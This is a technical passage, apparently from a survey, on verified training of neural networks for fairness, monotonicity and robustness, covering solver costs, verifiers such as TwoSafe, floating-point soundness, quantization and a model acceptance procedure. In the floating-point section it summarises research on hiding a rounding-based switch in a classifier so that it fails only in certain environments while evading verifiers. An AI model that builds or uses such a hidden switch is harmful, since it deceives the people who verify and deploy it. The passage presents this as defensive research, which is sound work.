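The theorem concerns the average result of an update, but the property must hold after the actual update. The difference can be seen in a small model with score w·x + v·s + b, where s is 1 or −1 and all weights start at zero. The gradient of the score with respect to v is s, so the gradients for the two values of s add up to zero. If p = 0.5, the expected change in v is also zero.

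The actual change depends on the random draws. Zhang and Sun use batches of 64 examples. In the first update, each example pushes v up or down by the same amount, so the pushes cancel only if exactly 32 go each way, which happens about 10% of the time. Otherwise, v is no longer zero, and changing s can change the class of anyone whose score is close enough to the threshold.

Zhang and Sun use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability of such deviations. If a unit's value has standard deviation σ and the program averages over n samples, the probability that an update moves it by more than τ is at most σ²/(nτ²). For σ = τ and n = 64, this bound is 1.6% per update. But 100 passes through the Adult training data take about 40,000 updates, so the inequality allows more than 600 deviations. Larger batches make them rarer but don't rule them out. In a web summary, Zhang and Sun write that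 randomised response ensures the gradient condition "at every update step", which is more than the theorem proves.

The argument has two other gaps, neither of which depends on randomness. Its proof of the update rule uses a linear approximation, which is generally exact only for infinitely small steps. The proof also assumes that the starting network gives the same score to people who differ only in s, whereas the verifier proves only that they receive the same class. Suppose the score is 0.001 + 0.0001·s and the threshold is zero. The score is positive for both values of s, so the verifier passes the network. An update then lowers the constant by 0.001, which the rule permits because the gradient with respect to the constant is the same for both values of s. The new score is 0.0001·s, so the class depends entirely on the sensitive attribute.

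The test results are consistent with networks that are very nearly fair. There were no violations among the 6,512 people in the Adult test set, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,000 people from the same population would be affected. This is strong evidence about people like those in the data, but it doesn't prove that the property holds over the whole input space.

### What the method adds to deleting the attribute

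The gradient condition also determines how much the network can learn from the sensitive attribute. Suppose s has two values, with gradients g₁ and g₂ for some weight. The expected gradient must be zero whichever value a person really has, so

p·g₁ + (1 − p)·g₂ = 0 and (1 − p)·g₁ + p·g₂ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (2p − 1)(g₁ − g₂) = 0, so p must be 0.5 unless the two gradients are equal. At p = 0.5, the randomised attribute carries no information about the person.

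A higher p lets the real attribute influence the model again. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of men and women, and 30% of the men and 10% of the women have high incomes. If s = 1 stands for men and p = 0.75, the small model's first updates raise v on average, and the network begins to favour men.

An input s that is pure noise cannot improve the network's predictions. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so averaging the scores over both values of s never gives a higher loss than the expected loss with a random s. Training can also avoid randomness in the updates by computing the gradient for both values of s at every example. As long as all first-layer weights on s are zero, the two contributions to each of them cancel exactly, so weights that start at zero stay there. The guarantee is then exact, but deleting s would give the same network.

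Zhang and Sun's experiments do not include a network trained without the attribute. Such a network would score 100% on their fairness measure without a verifier or any randomisation. We expect it would be about as accurate as theirs, because a randomised attribute cannot help a network predict anything. For the property they define, their method therefore has no clear advantage over deleting the attribute.

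### Networks that are monotonic by design

Restricting the weights can guarantee other properties exactly. The most common example is monotonicity, which *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes as a regulatory requirement in credit scoring and insurance pricing. The paper proves that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying its robustness. Both problems are co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A network whose weights are restricted to make it monotonic does not need the check.

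The simplest way to make a network monotonic is to use only non-negative weights. A weighted sum with such weights never falls when an input rises, and neither does ReLU, so the network's output cannot fall either. The network computes each weight as |u| or u², so gradient descent can change u freely without breaking the property. If the output should be monotonic in only some features, one can restrict just those features' weights in the first layer, along with all weights in later layers. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a recipe of this kind that also handles features that should lower the score.

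Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. Such a network cannot express the rule that an applicant is risky if both debt and missed payments exceed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and safe otherwise. The applicants (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) are both safe under this rule, so both must score below the threshold. Convexity forces their midpoint, (0.6, 0.6), below the threshold too, although it is risky under the rule.

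Bounded functions such as the sigmoid avoid this problem, but they are flat over much of their range, which slows gradient descent. Sartor and colleagues instead alternate ReLU with its mirror image, min(z, 0). For example, max(min(z, 0) + 1, 0) is 0 up to z = −1, rises to 1 at z = 0 and then stays flat, which no convex function can do. They prove that three hidden layers of this kind can match any monotonic function at any finite set of points. Using ReLU throughout, with non-positive weights, is equally expressive. With enough units and layers, the design therefore excludes only non-monotonic functions, as intended. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes that networks with fewer layers can be less expressive.

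According to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), the de facto standard among lenders is boosted decision trees, with monotonicity enforced as each tree is built.

### Projecting the weights after every step

Individual fairness in the Lipschitz form of Dwork and colleagues also follows from a restriction on the weights. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) sets a cap σₗ on the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix. After every gradient step, a projection brings any matrix that exceeds its cap back within the limit. If π(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to K possible actions, then for any two inputs x and x′

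‖π(x) − π(x′)‖₁ ≤ √K · (σ₁ · σ₂ · …) · ‖x − x′‖₂

The left-hand side adds up the differences between the two lists of probabilities. Zhang and Sun's condition concerns the expected gradient, but this projection acts on the actual weights, so its guarantee holds regardless of which batch is sampled.

The caps limit how sharply the network can distinguish between inputs. Suppose a network chooses between approval and refusal, and all its caps are 1. Raising the probability of approval from 10% to 90% requires the difference between the two scores to change by 4.39. This difference can change by at most √2 per unit of distance, so two applicants with those probabilities must be at least 3.1 apart. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, changing nine features from one extreme to the other gives a distance of 3, which is still too small. Raising the caps until their product is 10 reduces the required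 distance to 0.31, but two applicants only 0.1 apart may then have approval probabilities of 33% and 67%.

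## What it costs to verify during training

Training with a solver in the loop adds time equal to the number of solver calls multiplied by the average time per call. Each call takes longer when the property concerns pairs of inputs, because the solver has to handle two inputs at once.

### A budget for solver calls

MILP training runs a solver on every example in each pass to find the worst similar person. Suppose there are 30,000 examples and 50 passes, and each solve takes 0.1 seconds. Training then requires 1.5 million solves, which take 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours, if run one after another. Ordinary training of a small network on that much data can take less than a minute.

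A proof over all pairs takes longer, but training requires fewer of them. If each certificate takes the full 180 seconds that Benussi and colleagues allowed, certifying once at the end of training would take three minutes, and certifying after each of the 50 passes would take 2.5 hours. Certifying after every update, with 128 examples per update, would take about 24 days.

We can't use the published times for MILP training to work out how long one solve takes. The Adult training set has about 36,000 people, and Benussi and colleagues list 400 passes, with the fairness penalty active in the second half. One solve per person in each of those 200 passes would make 7.2 million solves, yet the smallest network trained in 121 minutes, which leaves about a millisecond per solve. A MILP solver is unlikely to be that fast. The listed passes may be single batches, which would help explain why SenSR,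 which attacks the network at every step, finished its 400 in 17 seconds, while ordinary training needed 21 seconds for 35.

Rule ensembles need far fewer calls to the verifier, since Chen and colleagues run it only after each pass through the data. But each call covers all pairs of inputs, and the search for counterexamples is still the bottleneck in their training. The projection after each update also tends to slow down, because every counterexample adds a constraint.

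### Why a single call can be slow

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If both cases can occur for the inputs being checked, the ReLU is undecided, and the solver may have to treat the cases separately. k undecided ReLUs can therefore produce 2ᵏ combinations. Two copies of the network have twice as many undecided ReLUs, which squares the number of combinations. With 20 undecided ReLUs per copy, one copy has about a million combinations and two copies have about a trillion. A solver that checked 1,000 combinations per second would need about 17 minutes for one copy and 35 years for two.

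A MILP solver solves a linear program at each step, and the computation this takes also grows with the network. Benussi and colleagues estimate that it grows with the cube of the network's size, so doubling the network could make each step take eight times as much computation.

MILP training avoids much of this because it fixes the input to one copy of the network. The input to the other copy must describe a similar person, which limits the values each ReLU there can receive and may determine in advance whether it is active.

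Solvers can also rule out large groups of combinations at once. On Adult, MILP training took 121 minutes with 8 hidden units, 169 with 16 and 302 with 64, so eight times as many units took only 2.5 times as long. Adding a layer increased the time more than widening one did, as a network with two layers of 16 units took 353 minutes, longer than one with a single layer of 64.

The integer programs for rule ensembles grow with the number of conditions and rules. Four newly built trees of depth 4 have up to 60 conditions and 64 rules, so the verifier needs up to 248 variables for a pair of inputs. For ten trees of depth 5, it needs up to 1,260.

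### What complexity theory supports

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but an algorithm that always found one in polynomial time would also solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time. No complete verifier can therefore always finish in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. The result also covers properties of pairs of inputs, because a product network is itself a ReLU network.

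Researchers used to make a stronger claim, that verification requires exponential time, based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis held that exponential time is needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that a list of conditions holds, each involving at most three of them. One can translate a 3-SAT problem into a network of proportional size, so the hypothesis would have implied the claim about verification. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The argument that verification requires exponential time therefore no longer works.

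Neither refutation speeds up existing verifiers. In principle, one can translate a ReLU network into a 3-SAT problem and use the new kind of algorithm, whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. But the translation has to reproduce the arithmetic for every weight, and a layer with 500 inputs and 500 units has 250,000 weights. So n can be far larger than the number of ReLUs, and the method may be slower than checking every combination of active and inactive units.

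Benussi and colleagues write that their solver's running time is exponential in the number of variables. This describes the worst case for their algorithm and does not rule out a faster algorithm.

### Reported training times

The table gives training times with and without the property. For rule ensembles, the longer times are medians over several classifiers. The GloRo figures are the time per pass multiplied by the number of passes.

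| Method and model | Training data | Hardware | Ordinary training | With the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule ensemble, 4 trees of depth 4 | 2,800 websites | – | about 1 minute | 25 minutes |
| Rule ensemble, usually 10 trees of depth 5 | 36,000 Twitter accounts | – | about 1 minute | 29 hours |
| Rule ensemble, 10 trees of depth 5 | 295,870 web addresses | – | about 1 minute | 3 days |
| MILP training, 8 to 64 hidden units | German and Crime, up to 1,600 examples | 2080 Ti GPU, 20-core Xeon | 6 seconds | 9 to 20 minutes |
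| MILP training, 8 to 64 hidden units | Adult and Credit, 24,000 to 36,000 people | 2080 Ti GPU, 20-core Xeon | 21 to 30 seconds | 2 to 12 hours |
| GloRo Net, convolutional | Tiny-ImageNet, 100,000 images | RTX 3080 GPU | 10 minutes | 9 hours |
| LCIFR | Adult | – | about 2 minutes | about 8 minutes |
| Zhang and Sun, six layers | Adult | – | about 2 minutes | about 2 minutes, plus verification of the starting network |

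The methods cannot be ranked by the times in these rows, because they provide different guarantees and were run on different datasets and machines. The rule-ensemble times include a proof for all pairs of inputs. MILP training checks only the neighbourhoods of training examples, and a certificate for all pairs takes up to three more minutes. A GloRo Net may abstain on an input, and Zhang and Sun's method covers only people who are identical except for the sensitive attribute.

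Training rule ensembles took 25 to about 4,300 times as long as ordinary training on the same data. MILP training took about 90 to 1,400 times as long, and training the GloRo Net took about 50 times as long. The GloRo Net was slower because each pass took four times as long as an ordinary one and it needed 800 passes instead of 58.

Benussi and colleagues report that MILP training took about three hours on average. The runs took about 15 minutes on the two small datasets and averaged about four hours on Adult and eight on Credit. A network with 100 hidden units took nine hours on Adult.

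They argue that the extra computation may be justified because it is done only once. That is reasonable for a credit model that stays in use for years, but spammers change their methods, and a spam filter that takes three days to retrain will lag behind them. Tuning multiplies the training time, so trying 20 settings for the web-address classifier would take 60 days on one machine.

### Verifiers for pairs of inputs

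Faster verifiers would speed up every method that calls one. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues reported times for the product-network approach on one AMD EPYC processor, using networks with at most 50 neurons. Five of their six fairness queries took between 7 and 26 seconds. The sixth, the proof for the COMPAS network at a confidence threshold of 0.999, took 171 minutes, whereas finding the counterexample at 0.99 took 26 seconds.

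A verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but to prove a property it must rule out every case. That probably explains part of the difference, though proving fairness for the German credit network took only 10 to 11 seconds. It is therefore hard to tell from a network's size how long a call will take. Running the slow query after each of 50 passes would add about six days to training.

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues introduced TwoSafe, a verifier that describes sets of inputs with zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and several directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. For two inputs between 0 and 1 that are at most 0.1 apart, TwoSafe writes

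x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. Changing a moves both inputs together, while b and c can separate them by up to 0.1. Athavale and colleagues used a proof assistant to check that such formulas produce every permitted pair and no others.

TwoSafe passes three zonotopes through the network, one for each copy and one for the difference between them. It handles weighted sums exactly, along with ReLUs that are always active or always inactive. For every other ReLU, it adds a direction to cover the approximation error. The third zonotope limits how far apart the copies can be. For example, suppose the score equals the input, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the two inputs differ by at most 0.1. Separate ranges for the two copies would allow the scores to differ by 1, but the difference zonotope limits this to 0.1.

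At the output, linear programs check whether the two copies could choose different classes with enough confidence. If the answer is unclear, TwoSafe halves the range of one of the numbers and checks both halves. Halving the range of *a* gives one set of inputs from 0 to 0.55 and another from 0.45 to 1. The sets overlap because cutting at 0.5 would put 0.49 and 0.51 in different halves, and TwoSafe would miss a conflict between them.

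The table gives TwoSafe's times for proofs in which each feature may change by 0.001. The first time in each cell is for the asymmetric property, which applies if either input is confident, and the second is for the symmetric one, which applies only if both are. The time limit was two hours.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC, classifies particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | timeout / timeout | 2.4 s / 5.4 s |
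| ACAS Xu, advises aircraft | 5 | 300 | 6,742 s / 6,355 s | 182 s / 146 s |
| HAR, recognises activities from sensor data | 561 | 500 | 1.4 s / 12.4 s | 2.4 s / 6.3 s |

The 2024 method proved none of these cases. It ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples. Its own experiments had used networks with at most 15 ReLUs, according to the 2026 paper.

The largest network was the quickest to verify at a threshold of 0.7, and the smallest could not be verified at all. The number of splits explains much of the difference in time between the HAR and ACAS Xu networks. TwoSafe needed no splits for the HAR proofs. For the symmetric property on ACAS Xu, it needed 2,838 splits at a threshold of 0.99 and 168,798 at 0.6, where the proof took 6,914 seconds. Each split took about 0.04 to 0.05 seconds at both thresholds. Even the larger number of splits is far below the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations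 of active and inactive ReLUs in two copies of a network with 300 ReLUs.

Some of these proofs cover less than they seem to. On ACAS Xu, the inputs were scaled from −1 to 1, but three of the five could vary by no more than 0.08 in total. TwoSafe also found no input in that region that reached the confidence threshold, so the property may hold only because there are no inputs it applies to. It did find such inputs for the other networks. On HAR, the proofs became harder when each feature could change by 0.01. At a threshold of 0.9, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property in 11 seconds but ran out of time on the asymmetric one.

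Fukuda and colleagues also split the problem into cases, but for the version of global robustness that limits the change in a score. Most verifiers that use this strategy, known as branch and bound, split on whether a ReLU is active or inactive. Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, splits on whether the ReLU's input is higher in the first copy or the second.

For the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where each input may change by at most 0.1, GROCET's bounds on differences allow the score to change by up to 0.3. Splitting on the sign of the difference at both ReLUs gives four cases, and the score can change by at most 0.2 in each of them, which matches the true maximum.

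SABRE uses quantities it has already calculated to estimate which split will tighten the bound most. In tests on 817 problems, with ACAS Xu networks and image classifiers, it solved more problems and took less time than methods that split on individual ReLUs. It is sound but incomplete. Even after a split, its calculation allows a ReLU to pass on anywhere from none to all of the difference, so some false alarms can remain.

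### Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest way to save time is to call the solver less often. In the first half of MILP training, the fairness penalty has no weight, so the solver's answers have no effect and the program can skip those calls. This saves 21 hours of the 42-hour budget. Solving for a random tenth of the examples in each batch would reduce the remaining 21 hours to about two, but training would then correct fewer neighbourhoods and the gradient would be noisier. If a method's guarantee comes from a final proof, earlier checks can be as infrequent as desired, but violations may then be discovered late.

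Time limits help when some verifier calls are much harder than others. Chen and colleagues start with a limit of 30 seconds. If the verifier finds a counterexample for any property, training continues with that counterexample. They raise the limit only when the verifier finds neither a counterexample nor a complete proof. The limit does not weaken the final guarantee, because training still ends with a proof. In MILP training, a solver that stops early may return an input that is not the worst one, in which case the update corrects a smaller violation.

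The solves within a batch are independent, so they can run in parallel. Benussi and colleagues ran them one after another on a machine with 20 cores. Using all 20 could shorten the 42 hours to about two, though the total computation would stay the same. Each update must still wait for the slowest solve in its batch. If 127 examples take 0.1 seconds each and one takes 10 seconds, the batch takes at least 10 seconds however many cores there are.

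Successive networks differ only slightly, so a verifier may be able to reuse earlier work. The worst input from the previous pass is still permitted, so evaluating the new network there immediately gives a lower bound on the current violation. An earlier proof can also be reused, with a looser bound. Suppose a verifier has proved that similar people's scores differ by at most 0.03, and later updates have changed no score by more than η. The scores now differ by at most 0.03 + 2η. If the requirement is 0.05, the old proof is sufficient until η exceeds 0.01. Bounding η over the whole input space is the difficult part. Differential zonotopes, which Athavale and colleagues adapted for TwoSafe, were originally used for a similar task, comparing two networks on the same input.

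Chen and colleagues can also make the solver's problem smaller by enforcing monotonicity on each new tree alone and leaving the earlier trees fixed. If every tree is monotonic, so is their sum. They can enforce stability the same way if the limits for the separate trees add up to no more than the limit for the whole classifier. With ten trees and a total limit of 8, each tree could change the score by at most 0.8. Working tree by tree excludes useful classifiers in which a large change in one tree cancels a change in another, and later training cannot improve the fixed trees.

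Training with output bounds does not use the solver. On CIFAR-10, a pass of GloRo training took 6.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 for ordinary training. GloRo also saves time by reusing its spectral norm estimates from one update to the next, since a small change in the weights changes the norms only a little. Output bounds make training faster, but loose ones can reduce accuracy.

One can also choose a model that is easier to verify. The HAR network in TwoSafe's tests was trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. This makes the network easier to verify, but a strong penalty can reduce accuracy. The penalty probably contributed to the short verification times, so those times may not apply to ordinarily trained networks with 500 ReLUs.

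Logic gate networks go further and avoid arithmetic on real numbers. Each unit combines two bits with a logical operation such as "and" or "or". Training selects the operations, and the finished network is a circuit. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* uses this structure to check global robustness and fairness with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Each gate needs at most four conditions, and two copies of the circuit need twice as many conditions as one.

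This check is still NP-hard in general, but the number of variables grows only in proportion to the number of gates. The 3-SAT algorithms from October 2026 therefore give a worst-case time below exponential for these networks, at least in theory. However, every feature has to enter as bits. If a network receives age only as answers to "over 25?", "over 40?" and "over 60?", it cannot distinguish a person of 41 from one of 59.

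## Why a trained model still has to be verified

Training alone rarely ensures that a classifier is robust or fair, so developers still need a final proof. Zhang and Sun cite a test of 25 existing classifiers with the fairness verifier Fairify, which found counterexamples for 19 and reached no verdict on the other 6. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because robustness is a statement about inputs outside the dataset. Training methods designed for robustness or fairness add a penalty or a search for violations, but a successful training run can still fall short of a proof in four ways.

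### Samples are not all inputs

Suppose a model has ten features, each between 0 and 1, and training checks a box of side 0.1 around each of 10,000 examples. Each box fills 0.1¹⁰ of the input space, so all the boxes together fill at most a millionth of it. Doubling their sides raises this limit to only about a thousandth. The model could violate the property anywhere outside the boxes.

These volumes exaggerate the problem for ordinary users, because most points in the cube describe people who don't exist. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that a network never receives in normal operation. But nobody has a precise definition of realistic inputs. The usual substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples, and a new applicant may fall outside all of them. An attacker can also seek out unrealistic inputs.

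Random testing has a similar limit. If thousands of random inputs reveal no violation, violations are probably rare, but an attacker needs only one.

### A penalty can lose to accuracy

Many methods train a model to minimise a weighted sum of the prediction loss and a penalty for violations. A violation therefore remains whenever removing it would increase the prediction loss by more than it reduces the weighted penalty.

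Let v be the difference in score between two people who differ only in sex, and suppose the predictions are best at v = 0.5. The loss is

λ(v − 0.5)² + (1 − λ)|v|

The minimum is at v = 0 when λ = 0.5, but at v = 0.375 when λ = 0.8, so even perfect optimisation then leaves most of the unfairness in place. If the penalty is v² instead of |v|, the minimum is at v = λ/2, which is above zero whenever accuracy has any weight.

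The average penalty can also be low when violations are large for a few people. If the penalty relies on an attack, as in Flinkow and colleagues' method, even an average of zero could mean that the attack missed the violations.

### A proof covers one set of weights

Suppose a linear score gives weight 0.09 to a sensitive attribute that is either 0 or 1. Changing the attribute must not change the score by more than 0.1, so a verifier passes the model. Training then takes one more step, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of −0.3 for this weight. The new weight is 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12, which violates the requirement.

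For a linear score, the trainer could reset the weight to 0.1. In a neural network, the effect of an attribute depends on many weights, so there is usually no such simple limit. Even averaging the weights of two verified networks, a common way to combine stages of a training run, can produce a network that violates the property.

### The search can fail

A training method that requires a proof may never produce one, because the loop of finding counterexamples and retraining may not end, gradient descent may settle on poor weights, or the verifier may run out of time.

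Sometimes no accurate model satisfies the property. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of men and women whose other features are identical, and 80% of the men and 30% of the women have high incomes. A classifier that uses sex to predict a high income for the men and a low one for the women is right 75% of the time, while one that must give both the same class is right at most 55% of the time. No training method can close this 20-point gap, because the property rules out the more accurate classifier.

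### Where a guarantee can come from

Some methods close the first three gaps. The table groups the main methods by the source of their guarantee. It assumes that the code is correct and that the model runs in the arithmetic used in the proof.

| Method | Source of the guarantee | What it covers | What remains unguaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection class, for networks or trees | Construction | All pairs of accepted inputs | Accuracy, the rejection rate and decisions made after a rejection |
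| Deleting the sensitive attribute, or averaging or maximising over its values | Construction | People who match on everything else | Discrimination through correlated features |
| Non-negative weights, or correcting predictions to be monotonic | Construction | Monotonicity for all inputs | Robustness, and fairness under a wider metric |
| Caps on the norms of the weight matrices | Construction | The change in probabilities between any two inputs | Equal decisions near a threshold |
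| Rule ensembles trained on counterexamples | Final verdict | All pairs, for each chosen property | Finishing in time with an accurate model |
| Neural networks trained on counterexamples | Final verdict, if the loop ends | The inputs named in the requirement | That the loop ends |
| MILP training followed by certification | Solver's bound on the finished network | The score difference for all similar pairs | Equal decisions near a threshold, and a small enough difference |
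| CertiFair | Final verdict for each partition | Pairs within a certified partition | Other partitions, and pairs from different partitions |
| ART | Bound, if its loss reaches zero | All inputs in the chosen regions | Everything in a region where the loss stays positive |
| GROCET | Bound, if it is low enough | The score difference for all close pairs | Equal decisions near a threshold |
| Certified training for images | Final verdict for each image | The neighbourhoods of the checked images | All other inputs |
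| LCIFR | Bound and final verdict for each person | That person and everyone similar | People without a certificate |
| ProF | Solver's constraints in the last step | 100 chosen people and everyone similar to them | Everyone else |
| SenSR, DL2 and other training on attacks alone | Nowhere | – | The property itself, even near the training data |
| Randomising the sensitive attribute during training | Nowhere for the actual weights | – | The property itself, since the theorem covers only the expected update |

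Training guarantees that the finished model has a property if either every set of weights the design allows has that property, or the procedure returns a model only with a proof for its final weights. A bound that reaches its target is one such proof. Otherwise, training does not guarantee the property, however well the model does in tests.

The claim about training with a verifier in the loop is therefore true if the verifier's results only influence the updates. This is the case in MILP training on its own, where the solver examines the neighbourhoods of training examples under weights that the next update replaces. The claim is false if the loop can end only with a proof, as in the method of Chen and colleagues, but that loop may not return a useful classifier in a reasonable time.

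A network trained with Zhang and Sun's method still needs its own proof, although they write that the training makes later verification unnecessary. Their theorem covers only the expected update.

### Proofs about real numbers and the code that runs

Most verifiers prove statements about an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. The deployed program usually works with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 when evaluated from left to right in this format, because there is no number between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 and the sum rounds to 2²⁴. Subtracting first gives 1, as does 64-bit arithmetic in either order.

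An attacker can use this difference to build a hidden switch into a network, so that it gives wrong answers only in certain environments. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) did this by adding units that compute sums of this kind to a digit-recognition network. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten at a time. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none reliably detected the switch based on precision or the hardest of those based on the order of additions.

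Networks trained honestly contain no such switch, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. The errors grow when a network runs in a number format with fewer bits. Murray ran three image classifiers in 16-bit arithmetic and found false certificates at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. These radii are still well below the 0.14 to 0.3 usually used to certify the same networks.

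Rounding can also break a guarantee that a network's design is meant to provide. The function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), rises with x, so a designer might use it in a monotonic network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the 32-bit version sometimes falls as x rises. It gives 0.9375 for x = 15, but 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. The second denominator should be 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers are further apart above 16 than below it, so the program rounds the denominator up to 16.00000381 and the quotient is too small.

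A ReLU network with non-negative weights avoids this problem if it always adds its terms in the same order. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so no rounded product or sum falls when an input rises. Deleting the sensitive attribute is also safe if the program performs identical operations for everyone. But if the order of additions depends on the batch, two applicants with the same remaining features can receive slightly different scores, and may receive opposite decisions if both scores are extremely close to the threshold.

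Szász and colleagues expect that sound verification of deployed networks will require strong assumptions about the environment. If the program always uses the same precision and order of operations, a verifier can calculate bounds in that order and account for every rounding step. A verifier can also add a margin for the greatest possible rounding error, as Murray's certifier does.

Verifying the program code directly would avoid the problem, but current tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs containing parts of neural networks or whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%.

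The code that prepares the data also needs checking. Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish the real-world objects a system handles from the lists of numbers its network receives. For example, if a program sorts incomes into bands and one band ends at $50,000, applicants earning $49,999 and $50,001 fall in adjacent bands. If the property treats only people in the same band as similar, a verifier that receives only the bands does not compare these two applicants.

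### Compression after training

Developers often shrink a model before deploying it. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Both can change a model much more than ordinary rounding does. In the linear example, rounding the weight of 0.09 to the nearest multiple of 0.125 gives 0.125, which exceeds the limit of 0.1.

Quantization keeps non-negative weights non-negative and deleted attributes deleted, but it usually makes orthogonal matrices non-orthogonal. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees has entries of about 0.707 in absolute value. Rounding them to 0.75 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.06, and ten such layers stretch it by a factor of 1.8. A network with a rejection class therefore needs new Lipschitz bounds after quantization.

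A compressed model can have similar accuracy to the original and still make different decisions. If 5% of the answers change from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one point although 9% of the answers changed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites tests of quantized language models in which 5% to 13.6% of answers changed between correct and incorrect while accuracy fell by less than 2%. In another test it cites, up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased, and uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

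The effect can also depend on how one quantizes the model. In *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025), one image classifier was 87.1% accurate under one quantization policy and 63.7% accurate under another.

*When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) proves that quantization does not change the predicted class for a single input if that class's score is far enough above the others. For example, if no score changes by more than 0.3, a lead of more than 0.6 is enough.

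A similar argument can extend a proof of global robustness to the compressed model. Suppose compression changes no class probability by more than 0.05, and a verifier has proved the symmetric confidence property for the original at a threshold of 0.75. If the compressed model gives a class a probability above 0.8, the original gives it more than 0.75, so both models predict that class. Any two close inputs that the compressed model classifies with confidence above 0.8 must therefore receive the same class.

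This does not work for the asymmetric property, which also covers close inputs that the model classifies with low confidence. The original model might give the right class a probability of 0.51 on such an input, and compression could lower it to 0.46. In either case, someone has to prove that the limit of 0.05 holds for all inputs, since a test set would only show the change on a sample of them. Verifying the compressed model directly is usually simpler.

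### An acceptance procedure

An organisation can use the following steps to decide whether to accept a model:

1. Before training, fix the property, the similarity metric, all tolerances and the range of admissible inputs. Also set the lowest acceptable accuracy and the highest acceptable rejection rate. This prevents anyone from choosing a metric that happens to suit the finished model.
2. Finish all rounding, pruning and quantization, then freeze the weights. Record the number format, software version, hardware and batch size that the deployed system will use, along with the code that prepares the inputs.
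3. Run a sound verifier on the frozen model over the whole declared range of inputs. If the guarantee comes from the model's construction, verify the assumptions instead, such as the signs of the weights or the Lipschitz bounds.
4. Accept only a completed proof. A timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown" leaves the property unproved.
5. Report the rejection rate, the accuracy and balanced accuracy, and the share of constant regions.
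6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 after every retraining, and after any change to the weights, the number format or the code that prepares the inputs.

A model may satisfy the property only because it ignores most of its inputs. To check for this, one can divide the input space by the categorical features and measure the share of regions that are constant, meaning that the model gives everyone in the region the same class. Two people with different classes are enough to show that a region is not constant, but showing that it is constant requires a proof. In a loan model, a high share would mean that income and other numerical features hardly affect the decision. If the model can also output ⊥, regions where it outputs ⊥ for everyone need a separate count.

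Step 3 has become easier for properties of pairs. A new version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for describing properties to verifiers, lets users refer to the same network more than once. They can therefore state global robustness without first building a product network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that entrants could handle most problems in this format.

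The competition also shows that verification tools can give wrong answers. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and the organisers counted one of its answers as wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 wrong answers. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Some false proofs may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and reject a proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

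A user can therefore run two independently written verifiers and investigate any disagreement. Checking how a tool reaches a positive verdict also helps. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer describes these answers as unsound. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for verifiers to output a proof for each positive verdict. A smaller program could then check the proof, so users would no longer have to trust the whole verifier.

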